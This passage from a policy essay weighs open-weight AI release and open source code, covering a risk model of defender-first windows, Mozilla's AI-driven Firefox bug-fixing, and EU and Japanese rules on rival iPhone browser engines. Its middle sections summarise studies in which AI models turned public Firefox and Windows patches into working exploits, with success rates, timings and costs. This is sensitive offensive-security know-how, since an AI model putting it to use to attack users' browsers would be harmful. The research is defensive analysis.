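*q*e^(−λ*t*).

This is the actor-by-actor version of marginal risk, and it applies to benefits too. With *q* = 1 for everyone, the results after one year are:

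| Group | Substitution rate a year | Share with a substitute | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 |

Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers, because more of the attackers would have had the capability anyway. Swapping the two rates swaps the results, so release adds 0.50 to attackers and 0.39 to defenders. Commey gives a more extreme case, with rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, in which release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Something like this could happen if the defenders were a few large companies with good models of their own and the attackers were small gangs.

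Equal usefulness is a simplification. Commey's baseline actually gives attackers 1.10 units from the model and defenders 0.95, perhaps a fair guess if generating attacks is easier than checking patches. After one year, release then adds 0.43 to attackers and 0.47 to defenders, which is nearly even. Defenders gain more only if

0.95 / 1.10 > e^(−(0.95 − 0.70)*t*),

which is true only after about seven months. Before that, too few attackers have found a substitute to make up for their greater use of the model. So two people who agree on every number could still disagree about whom a release helps, because one of them is thinking about next spring and the other about the next two years.

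### When a defender-first window works

During a defender-first window, selected defenders have the model but aren't safe until they have used it to find flaws, written patches and got them installed. Commey gives this work a constant rate of μ a year. The window works if the defenders finish before attackers get a substitute and before the public release at time τ.

The chance that defenders finish in a tiny interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*)d*t*, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives

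∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)*t*) d*t* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose μ is 4, so that defenders need three months on average, and λ is 0.95 as before. With no time limit, defenders would win 81% of the time. They would win about 57% of the time with a three-month window, but only about 14% with a two-week window. Even these figures are optimistic, because 4 is the top of the main range that Commey tests. With the baseline rate of 2.5, the figures for the two windows fall to about 42% and 9%.

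Speeding up defenders can be worth more than giving them extra time. Extending the three-month window to a year would raise its chance of working from 57% to about 80%. Doubling the defenders' rate to 8 would achieve about the same without the extra nine months. A lab may therefore do better to pay for testing and installing patches than to hold the model back for longer. If defenders are slow enough, waiting hardly helps. In one of Commey's examples, with μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a one-year window works 11% of the time, and a longer one would not do noticeably better.

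The formula covers one typical deployment, so a successful window doesn't mean that everyone is safe. In the baseline, the selected defenders have less than half the reach that defenders would have after an open release. Commey also leaves out the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model or that attackers learn about flaws from the defenders' patches. Either would make the window less useful, and the second is likely to matter for software, where each patch starts its own patch gap.

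### Why a delay advantage doesn't settle the policy

Release can increase harm even if it adds more capability to defenders than to sophisticated attackers. Suppose each unit of capability lets defenders prevent 10 units of harm and lets sophisticated attackers cause 10. With the figures in the table, release prevents 5.0 units of harm and adds 3.9 from sophisticated attackers. Opportunists also gain a full unit of capability, and if they cause just 2 units of harm with it, the total added harm is 5.9, more than the 5.0 prevented. The benefit of release disappears if opportunists are about 11% as harmful per unit of capability as sophisticated attackers.

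Nobody can recall published weights, so release can also cause a permanent loss that outweighs the advantage. Commey considers a state that already has a substitute, so that withholding a model no longer denies it anything. Release is then better only if its net benefit each year exceeds ρ times the expected one-time loss. If ρ is 0.35 and the expected loss is 10 units, the net benefit must exceed 3.5 units a year indefinitely. The expected loss may be the hardest number in the calculation to estimate, especially if it represents a small chance of a catastrophe.

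Commey also compared all four policies in 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These shares depend heavily on which inputs Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey widened the input ranges, controlled access came out best in 32% of combinations and safeguarded weights in 33%.

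Controlled access did better in 25% of cases in the quarter of the range where attackers find substitutes most slowly, and in 13% in the quarter where they find them fastest, as one would expect from the argument about delay. But the amount of opportunistic misuse made a much bigger difference. Controlled access did better in 2.5% of cases at the low end of misuse and in 38% at the high end. It may therefore be a mistake to debate only how soon foreign governments will catch up.

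Some of the assumptions matter as much as the inputs. Commey treats the groups' searches as independent, but if the main substitute is a rival's open weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. Measured lags between closed and open models don't show how long a particular attacker or hospital needs to put a model to use. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for running its open-weight model Kimi K3, so a small defender could download it and still be unable to run it.

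The baseline model assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. When Commey added delays, immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only if defenders put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did. That condition is hard to meet because defenders have a longer route to using the weights.

A lab's own choice about whether to restrict a model is a poor guide to the public interest. A lab that sells access to a hosted model earns money from a restriction even if the restriction delays no attackers, so it may restrict too much. It may also release too much if it publishes weights to undercut a competitor or establish a standard, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse. Governments therefore have a reason to override the lab's choice, as Tang's fourth premise requires, but that reason could equally justify ordering a lab to wait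 or to publish.

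## Browsers: open code and the time it takes to update

Browsers are the first of Tang's two precedents, and they come close to the ideal case for publishing code. A browser's engine turns a web page's code into what the user sees. Mozilla publishes Firefox's engine, and Google publishes most of the code behind Chrome, so anyone can search this code for flaws. Attackers have good reason to look, because a browser runs code from strangers whenever someone opens a page.

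### Why browsers seem to meet the conditions

Attackers would learn of many flaws even if the code were secret, because they can attack a browser repeatedly with little effort. Swire argues that secrecy is a weak defence under those conditions.

Open code helps defenders because Mozilla's engineers can fix the bugs it reveals and outsiders have a reason to help them. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025) lists rewards of $500 to $20,000 for reporting security bugs. Mozilla paid 31 rewards in one quarter, which made the reward programme one of its main sources of reports, though most of the bugs were of low or moderate severity.

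The flaws are mostly programming errors, so a fix usually exists. Sometimes Mozilla can block a whole type of attack instead of fixing flaws one at a time. After several researchers had broken through one of Firefox's protective layers by the same route, Mozilla changed the design to block that route. When it later had AI models attack the browser, it saw in its logs that they had tried the route many times and failed.

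Fixes also reach users quickly. Firefox downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser. Mozilla keeps the details of a fixed bug private until most users have the update, according to its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), which also reports a second consecutive industry award for fast patching.

Finally, Firefox limits the damage from a mistake by running each website in its own sandbox, a process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who finds a flaw in the engine usually needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

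### Mozilla's own verdict

All five conditions therefore seem to hold, but Mozilla didn't think defenders had been winning. In *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026), it wrote that security had until then been "offensively-dominant". A browser has so many places to attack that nobody could defend them all with the available tools, and an attacker needs only one. Mozilla said the industry had fought to a draw at best and had quietly given up on eliminating attacks. The industry aimed instead to make them so expensive that only organisations with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

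This contradicts the usual argument that openness is safe because browsers are both open and safe. Publishing the code may still have been the right choice, since attackers might have done even better against a closed Firefox. But the benefits of public code were evidently limited. Two of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in 2026 were 15 and 20 years old. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those years, but either nobody noticed the bugs or nobody reported them to Mozilla.

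Mozilla argues that AI shifts the balance towards defenders. Its main automated method for finding flaws used to be fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of unusual input and watches for crashes. Fuzzing reaches some parts of a browser much better than others, and skilled people who reasoned about the code found flaws it missed. That gap favoured attackers, who could spend months of expert work on one flaw while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. If a machine can cheaply find whatever an expert can, attackers gain much less from those months of work. Mozilla said it had seen no kind of flaw that people can find and the newest model can't, and it concluded that "the defects are finite".

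Mozilla expects to reach the stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model at which better tools for everybody help defenders. That requires Mozilla to remove flaws faster than its programmers add them. The long-term studies of OpenBSD and Firefox are encouraging on this point. But Mozilla warned that greater use of AI in programming could make code too complex for people to understand, and that bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla was also announcing its own success with a partner's product, so the results deserve more weight than the forecast.

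### What the AI models found

The partner was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic chose Firefox as a difficult test because it is complex and among the most thoroughly tested open-source projects. After 20 minutes, Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw, in the part of the engine that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Anthropic says one researcher confirmed the flaw on a separate machine with the latest Firefox, two more confirmed it, and the team sent Mozilla a report with a proposed patch. The collaboration led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, released in February 2026.

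Mozilla then got early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 of the bugs the model found in Firefox 150. In April as a whole, Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423: the 271, 41 reported by people outside Mozilla, and 111 more that Mozilla found itself. Mythos Preview found roughly a third of those 111, which were fixed in other releases. Other AI models found another third, and older methods such as fuzzing found the rest. The AI models Mozilla used therefore found about four-fifths of the month's total.

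Such numbers would mean little if the reports were wrong, as most AI reports were until recently. Maintainers of open-source projects had complained of receiving many plausible but false AI reports, each of which took far longer to check than to generate. Mozilla's early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be useful.

The difference in 2026 was that the models could test whether a suspected bug was real. Mozilla built a system that assigns a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug and asks for a test case that triggers it. The system then runs the test case in Firefox. If nothing goes wrong, it discards the suspected bug. If the browser mishandles its memory, a monitoring tool detects the error, and the engineers have a test case that reproduces it. They then remove duplicates, rate the bug, write and review a patch, and test it.

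Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger the bug, but not necessarily that someone could take over a computer with that bug alone. Mozilla bases the rating on how the program fails and generally doesn't build an attack to check, since it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs.

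The public record does not have 271 separate entries for these bugs. Software makers list vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue under CVE numbers, and Mozilla used to group the bugs it had found itself. Firefox 150 had three such group entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because it includes bugs found by Mozilla's other methods. Three flaws that Anthropic had reported separately each got their own CVE number.

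Mozilla has since changed this practice and now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They warn that CVE counts alone are a poor measure of security, because no rule obliges companies to list what they find internally. Firefox 159, released on 27 October 2026, had 167 entries by the count in Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. Because the reporting practice changed, the difference between that count and the three group entries for Firefox 150 does not show that the browser became less secure.

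### How much of this is due to openness

A company doesn't need to publish its code to benefit from AI bug-finding. Mozilla's engineers could have run the same models on a private codebase. Microsoft keeps the Windows source closed, yet it shipped more than 5,100 security fixes across its products between January and mid-November 2026, up from an average of around 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) attributes the increase to AI tools.

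Public code mainly makes it easier for outsiders to help find bugs. In April, outsiders reported about 10% of the bugs that Mozilla fixed. In Firefox 159 their share was 39%, with 41 bugs from OpenAI and 24 from independent researchers. These figures probably understate the contribution of openness, because Anthropic also started as an outsider. But they also include reports that Mozilla might have received even if Firefox's code were closed, since people also report flaws in Windows, which is closed.

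Mythos Preview, the AI model behind most of the April fixes, was not open either. Mozilla had it about four months before Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of GLM 5.3, which matched Mythos Preview on some tests of building attacks. Mozilla's record is therefore evidence for keeping code open while giving defenders the AI model first, and much weaker evidence for opening both at once.

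Nobody knows how many attacks the fixes prevented. By mid-November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVE entries assigned in 2026 had appeared on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The list misses attacks that nobody noticed, but the figures suggest that most fixed flaws would never have hurt anyone.

On the other hand, AI may make it more likely that somebody else finds the same flaw, and the likelihood of rediscovery was the weak point in Rescorla's case against disclosure. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which another researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. These cases don't establish how often rediscovery happens, but under Rescorla's rule even a modest chance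 of it can justify disclosure when updates install automatically.

### From a visible fix to a working attack

Attackers can also learn from every fix where a flaw was. Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them, so the patch gap starts before users can install them. This used to matter less because attackers needed time and rare skills to work out what a fix was for. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

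Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much Anthropic's models shorten that time. They gave the models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models saw the code changes, the component's name and the severity rating, but not Mozilla's private bug reports or tests. They had no internet access.

Mythos Preview triggered the original flaw in 14 of the 18 cases and built a working attack in eight. Opus 4.8 built two working attacks, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. Mythos Preview's fastest attack took just under an hour, and its eight attacks together took about 12 hours, counting only the quickest of several trials in each case. Half of the 18 fixes were public at least 19 days before the release that contained them. An attacker who had started work on the fastest case when Mozilla published the fix would have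 finished 18 days before Firefox 148 came out.

These attacks targeted the JavaScript engine by itself, without the sandbox and the rest of the browser. In the autumn, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested complete versions of Firefox with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model broke into all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, the model produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

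The researchers allowed the model 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, then let it work without further help. Mozilla publicly describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model identified which ones mattered for security.

Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. With preparation, which included building a realistic test environment, the total for Firefox was more than $100,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so the results differed, but the money spent did not differ by a factor of 100. Open code can't explain the difference, because outsiders can read most of Chrome's code too. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed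 against Chrome. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in a test by Anthropic, a smaller version of GLM 5.3 did build an attack from a disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one.

The visible fixes weren't always enough. Against the most recent Firefox versions, the model also needed an unpublished flaw, which it found anew in each attempt, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*. This weakens Mozilla's hope of finding all the defects, since the flaw had survived eight months of searching with frontier models. But if the model finds a flaw repeatedly, defenders could find it too by running the same model. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it.

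Ament and colleagues show that attackers can learn from a defender's patches, a possibility that Commey's model of a defender-first window leaves out. But Epoch's experiment took place in a laboratory and doesn't show that criminals are doing the same. Ament and colleagues also make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, writes that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some fixes for bugs that stronger models had found.

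More fixes also give attackers more patches to choose from. If a capable model has an 8-in-18 chance of turning each patch into a working attack on the engine, as in Anthropic's test, and the chances are independent, five visible patches give it about a 95% chance of at least one working attack. The more bugs Mozilla finds and fixes, the more the speed of its updates matters.

### What the Windows test shows about secrecy

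Mythos Preview could also turn patches into attacks when the source code was closed. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 21 patches for the kernel, or core, of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. It had to work from the compiled program, which computers can run but people can hardly read. It triggered 18 of the flaws and turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000.

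| | Firefox JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open | Closed |
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws triggered by Mythos Preview | 14 (78%) | 18 (86%) |
| Working attacks by Mythos Preview | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Working attacks by Opus 4.8 | 2 (11%) | 0 |

The test shows that closed code no longer reliably protects software once a patch is out, at least against a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Attackers could always compare patched and unpatched copies of a program without the source, but AI has made it easy.

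But the difference between the 44% and 38% success rates doesn't measure the value of secrecy. Two more successes on Windows would have reversed the order. The Windows task was also harder, since attacks had to gain full control of the system, while the Firefox attacks only had to defeat the JavaScript engine. For Windows, the model had a rough reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public description of each flaw, but it got no such descriptions for Firefox. Secrecy may still hold back weaker attackers, since Opus 4.8 built no working attack on Windows, though the harder task could also explain that. The test also didn't cover unpatched flaws, where closed code might slow down attackers and outside defenders alike, as Anderson assumes.

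Timing may matter more than access to the source code. Outsiders usually see a Windows fix on the day Microsoft ships it, whereas they could see half of the tested Firefox fixes at least 19 days before release. Ament and colleagues recommend that Mozilla develop security fixes in private and publish them together with the update, which could remove most of this head start without closing Firefox's source code. However, fewer outsiders would then test a fix before it reached everybody.

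Microsoft's users aren't protected as soon as a patch is released either. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview built all eight attacks in less time than that.

### Spacing out the fixes

Mozilla answered on 29 October with a plan that leaves the code open. It had already halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It had also resumed withholding the tests that check whether a bug has returned, because such a test can show an attacker how to trigger the bug.

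Shorter release cycles greatly reduce users' exposure but don't eliminate it. If an attack takes two days to build, a fix that is visible for 19 days before release leaves users exposed for 17 days. Shortening that gap to seven days leaves them exposed for five, a reduction of about 70%. When an attack took a month to build, neither gap would have exposed anyone before the release. Epoch's six versions came out about a week apart, and the model broke into all of them.

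The new part of Mozilla's plan is to publish fixes for the engine and the sandbox at different times, because an attacker usually needs a flaw in each. The technology writer Eric Thomas explains that the periods when the fixes are visible but not yet widely installed would then overlap less, and someone who learned of one flaw from its fix would have fewer clues to the other.

For example, suppose an engine fix becomes visible on day 0 and ships on day 7, the same day a sandbox fix becomes visible. Someone who updates that day never has both flaws exposed at once, but someone who waits until day 10 has both exposed for three days. The plan therefore best protects users who update promptly.

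The plan also has a drawback. If Mozilla held back a sandbox fix for a week to avoid an overlap, anyone who found the flaw independently could use it for another week. Bobby Holley, the Mozilla engineer who set out the plan, says the company doesn't want to slow down its fixes, but Antipov reports that Mozilla has to coordinate several development processes first and hasn't announced a start date.

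Spacing out fixes wouldn't have stopped Epoch's attacks on the latest versions, because the model got only part of what it needed from a fix and found the rest itself. The plan works against attackers who can use a published fix to build an attack but can't find a new flaw. Mozilla is counting on its own searches to leave few new flaws for open-weight models to find.

### What depends on speed and money

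The first condition holds for browsers, and probably more strongly over time. Attackers can study a browser whether or not its maker publishes the source, and AI makes it easier both to find flaws independently and to compare old and new versions. Fixes also exist for nearly all the flaws. The sandbox limits the harm from a single flaw, although Epoch's result shows that a cheap model can sometimes get past it.

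Whether defenders can use what they learn depends heavily on their resources. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, and Mozilla already had a security team, years of experience with fuzzing and early access to the best models. Mozilla says anyone can start with a simple prompt, but that most of the surrounding system has to suit the particular project and every bug still needs careful human work. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings could receive 50 correct AI reports and have no time to act on them, while attackers can run the same model on the same public code.

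The condition least certain to hold is that fixes arrive quickly. Natalie Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, divides patching into six stages: assessing the report, writing the patch, testing it, sometimes waiting for a partner such as a phone network to approve it, delivering it, and getting the user to activate it, often with a restart. AI can speed up the early stages, but it can't make a phone network approve an update or a user restart a browser any sooner.

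Even Firefox updates don't reach everyone equally fast. Linux users who installed the browser through their system's software catalogue have to update it there. Firefox 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or older, or on macOS 10.14 or older, and Mozilla will supply those machines with security updates only until March 2027. Delays can be much longer outside browsers. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial control systems, which stay vulnerable long after a fix appears because they often have fixed maintenance periods or can't be switched off.

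The browser record thus supports publishing source code for products that update themselves within days and have maintainers with the resources to keep up. A law requiring open code from every software maker would also cover many with neither fast automatic updates nor those resources. Mozilla and Google publish their code by choice, so their experience can't show how well a requirement would work.

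## Browsers: laws that admit rival engines on security conditions

Mozilla and Google chose to publish their code, but the European Union and Japan now require Apple to let rival browser engines run on the iPhone. Both allow Apple to set security conditions. This combination of a required interface and a baseline is the closest match among browsers to what Tang proposes. Apple has to give rival engines access to the phone functions its own engine already uses, but it doesn't have to publish any source code.

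### Why iPhone browsers use Apple's engine

Apple's WebKit, Google's Blink and Mozilla's Gecko are the three widely used browser engines. Apple has historically required every browser on the iPhone to use WebKit, as Shivam explains in *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions*. Chrome and Firefox on the iPhone have their own menus but display web pages with the same engine as Apple's Safari. If WebKit lacks a feature, websites can't use it in any iPhone browser.

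Apple defends its control on security grounds. Its *Using alternative browser engines in the European Union* describes engines as one of the most common targets for attackers, because they constantly process untrusted content and can see sensitive data. A fast engine also needs to create machine code while it runs, which iOS doesn't let ordinary apps do because an attacker could misuse the ability. With one engine, Apple can fix a flaw for every browser on the phone at once. The argument has some merit, because engines may well differ in how safe they are, as Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox and Chrome suggested.

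A single engine is a single point of failure, but adding a second protects the average user less than this suggests. If each engine has one serious flaw a year, a user of either one still faces one flaw a year. A second engine does reduce the number of people exposed at the same time, and it lets them switch while they wait for a fix. But it also adds code to the phones of people who install it, because other apps on those phones still use WebKit.

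The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) answered the security argument more directly in a 2022 market study, saying the evidence it had seen did not suggest material differences in security between WebKit and other engines. Its final report on mobile browsers, in March 2025, blamed Apple's rule requiring browsers to use WebKit for preventing rivals from adding their own features, according to MacRumors' *UK Regulator Blames Apple for Stifling Mobile Browser Competition* (2025). The CMA also found that Safari had received earlier or fuller access to some functions of WebKit and the operating system, as Engadget's *UK watchdog finds Apple's mobile browser policies are restricting innovation* reports. Security hardly explains Safari's earlier access, even if it may explain why Apple wants every browser to use WebKit.

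Apple also has a commercial reason to keep the rule. Open Web Advocacy, a non-profit group that campaigns for competition between browsers, argues that the rule protects Apple's income from Safari and stops web apps from competing with apps in its App Store. This is a reason not to let Apple alone judge whether security requires the rule, even though its security argument may still be right.

### The law in the EU, Japan and the UK

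The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, companies the European Commission has designated because they control an important platform. Article 5(7) forbids a gatekeeper from requiring other businesses to use its browser engine in services they offer through that platform. Under Article 6(7), the gatekeeper must give them free and effective access to the same hardware and software features its own services use.

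The ban on imposing an engine has no security exception of its own, but the duty to give access does, as does Article 6(4), which covers outside apps and app stores. These exceptions let a gatekeeper take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the integrity of its system. Open Web Advocacy's *Will Apple ever let browsers and Web Apps compete fairly?* points out that Apple has to prove its measures meet this test. These duties took effect for Apple on 7 March 2024.

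Japan passed a similar law in June 2024. Apple must not prevent app developers from using other engines, but it may take exceptional measures to protect security, privacy and young people, according to Clifford Chance's *Japan to Implement New Ex-Ante Regulations on Mobile OS, App Stores, Browsers* (2024). The Japanese regulator designated Apple in March 2025, and the duties took full effect on 18 December that year, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Japan’s Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines* (2025). Open Web Advocacy reads the regulator's July 2025 guidelines as also forbidding Apple to hinder the adoption of other engines. This matters because a company can allow other engines and still make them impractical to use.

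The UK has the power to make Apple allow rival browser engines but has not used it. The CMA's *Apple's mobile platform* records that the regulator designated Apple on 22 October 2025 as having "strategic market status", a status that covers its browser and engine. The designation lasts five years and lets the CMA impose requirements, but imposes none itself. In November 2026 the CMA still listed removing the WebKit rule as future work. It had meanwhile accepted voluntary commitments from Apple on how developers can request access to other iPhone functions.

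### What Apple asks of a rival engine

Apple began allowing other browser engines on the iPhone in the EU with iOS 17.4 in early 2024, and in Japan with iOS 26.2. Its main conditions for a browser with its own engine are nearly the same in both places.

| Condition | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|
| Pass 90% of the Web Platform Tests and 80% of Test262, a test suite for JavaScript | Websites work properly |
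| Use memory-safe programming languages, or features that make other languages safer, for all code that processes web content | Fewer memory errors for attackers to exploit |
| Run parts of the browser in separate processes | A successful attack spreads less |
| Fix most flaws within 30 days and put fixes before new features | Known flaws don't stay open |
| Block cross-site cookies by default | Less tracking |
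| Distribute the browser as an app for the EU or Japan only | No evident security purpose |

The conditions on memory safety and separate processes address how attackers break into browsers. They also let a company keep older code in a less safe language if it adds protections. Apple's *Using alternative browser engines in Japan* is more specific and names Memory Integrity Enforcement, a feature of newer iPhones that catches certain memory errors as they happen.

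The deadline is lenient. Apple gives 30 days as an example of a timely response even for the simplest flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since AI models can turn a published fix into an attack within hours, a browser could meet Apple's deadline and still leave its users exposed for weeks during the patch gap. Under Apple's rules, apps that only embed an engine to show web pages must also adopt each new version of the engine within 15 days.

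The test scores are stricter but have less to do with security. Open Web Advocacy called the 90% requirement "nonsensical" because there is no generally accepted set of tests from which to calculate it. Apple's terms do define the total, as the highest number of subtests that any browser has run, as shown on the front page of the site that publishes the results. The score can therefore be calculated, but the threshold can rise as tests are added. Suppose the highest number is 2 million. A rival must then pass 1.8 million subtests, and it passes 1.85 million. If another company adds 100,000 subtests for features that only its own browser has, the threshold rises to 1.89 million and the rival fails, although its engine has not changed.

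A test of website compatibility may spare users some frustration, but they can notice when a browser doesn't work and delete it, whereas they can't judge how well its engine resists attack. Open Web Advocacy accepts the aim of protecting the phone but would leave performance and functionality to competition.

Japan's terms also allow only a "browser engine steward", the organisation with primary responsibility for a distinct engine, to embed an engine in other apps for browsing. A steward can fix a flaw itself, whereas a company that uses somebody else's engine may have to wait for a fix. But the condition would presumably exclude smaller companies such as Brave and Vivaldi, which build their browsers on Google's engine, no matter how quickly they install Google's fixes.

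### Why no rival engine has shipped

Nearly three years after Apple published its European conditions, no developer had launched an iPhone browser with another engine, according to Mozilla's *Why there are still no non-WebKit browsers on iOS* of 20 November 2026. Open Web Advocacy's *A competitive web. A stronger Europe*, an open letter from a coalition that includes Mozilla, makes the narrower claim that no browser maker has been able to move its existing EU users to its own engine. Both claims come from Apple's opponents, but a launched browser would be publicly visible in an app store, so Apple could easily refute them if they were false.

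Mozilla's main complaint is that it can't add Gecko to the Firefox app people already have, because Apple allows an app with its own engine to be distributed only in the EU. Mozilla would have to publish a second Firefox and persuade people to download it and move their bookmarks, passwords and history. Apple's terms allow two apps to share such data if the user signs in to both, so the move might be easier for people with a Firefox account than Mozilla suggests. But people without an account would have to move their data by hand, and many would give up.

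Maintaining two versions of its browser would cost Mozilla almost as much if few people switched. If 40% of its European iPhone users installed the new app, Mozilla would have to maintain a Gecko version for them and a WebKit version for the other 60% and everyone outside the EU. *Mozilla refuses to build an EU-only Gecko* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that Mozilla has declined to maintain both and wants Apple to adopt one set of rules worldwide.

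Apple could answer that the Act binds it only in the EU, so it is free to keep its policy elsewhere. That explains why the permission ends at the border, but not why one app can't contain both engines and use Gecko only where the law requires Apple to allow it. Such an app would be larger and harder to test, and Apple may have technical objections that it hasn't published. The barrier Mozilla describes publicly isn't a security measure. Outsiders can't check how much trouble the security conditions cause, because one condition, according to Mozilla, forbids it to disclose non-public information about the project.

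Apple made rival engines harder to keep safe by restricting where developers could test them. MacRumors' *Testing of iOS Browsers With Third-Party Engines Geofenced to EU* (2024) reported that developers could test their engines only on devices in the EU, which could have delayed security fixes by teams based elsewhere. Open Web Advocacy reported that Apple lifted this restriction with iOS 18.2, after feedback from developers and the Commission. Apple still required a separate app.

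Apple revised its European terms again in August 2026. The main changes listed in its *Changes for apps in the European Union* cover payments, commissions, child safety and rival app stores, but not browser engines. In late November, the coalition asked the Commission to open formal proceedings. The signatories represent an estimated 45,000 to 55,000 businesses and organisations, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Europe Rallies for a Free and Competitive Web on iOS* (2026). The Commission called browser competition a priority and said it was in dialogue with Apple, but had opened no proceeding on engines, as Clubic's *Navigateurs sur iPhone* reports. The Commission could fine Apple up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

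The same Act's requirement that Apple let people choose their default browser has worked better. Mozilla says daily use of Firefox on iPhones in the EU has doubled since 2024. Offering the choice takes little more than a screen with a list of browsers, and anyone can see whether it appears. Opening iPhones to another engine is harder because it requires continuous technical cooperation from Apple, which is expected to lose from the change.

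Nobody has shipped a rival engine, so there is also no record of how one affects security. The European and Japanese laws show that a government can require an open interface and allow a security baseline. So far they provide no evidence for or against Tang's claim that this is safe.

### Baselines that browser makers write together

Some of Apple's conditions draw on work that browser makers do together. For example, a browser that keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities must take part in the CA/Browser Forum.

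A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real website of, say, a bank. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the web address and then signs the certificate. Any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for almost any address, so one careless authority can endanger people who visit websites that have never dealt with it. Everyone therefore has an interest in a minimum standard for all authorities.

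The Forum brings authorities and browser makers together, and its Baseline Requirements have applied since 2012. They set out how an authority must check who controls an address and how quickly it must cancel a faulty certificate. It has 24 hours if somebody has stolen the certificate's secret key, for example, and five days for many lesser faults. A rule change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers.

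The two sides aren't equally powerful, though. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. The authorities had to comply, because hardly any website would buy a certificate that iPhones reject. Even a jointly written baseline can therefore depend on one company's control over its users. Apple used that control to make a safety rule stricter for all authorities alike.

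Public certificate logs make it easier to enforce the rules. A certificate authority submits each certificate to logs that anyone can read and nobody can remove an entry from unnoticed. Chrome and Safari have required this for all new certificates since 2018. A website's owner can monitor the logs and discover within hours that somebody has obtained a certificate for the site. Attackers learn little from the logs, mainly the names of some servers that companies would have preferred to keep private. The logs are a good example of openness that favours defence, though they open records rather than code.

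The Web Platform Tests began as a tool for cooperation too. Browser makers and other contributors write small programs that each check one detail of browser behaviour, and a public website compares the results for the main browsers. A browser that fails a test stays on the market, and its developers can see what to fix. Apple made scores on these tests a condition for admitting rival engines, which gives companies a reason to argue about which tests should count towards the total.

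### How browsers withdrew trust from Symantec

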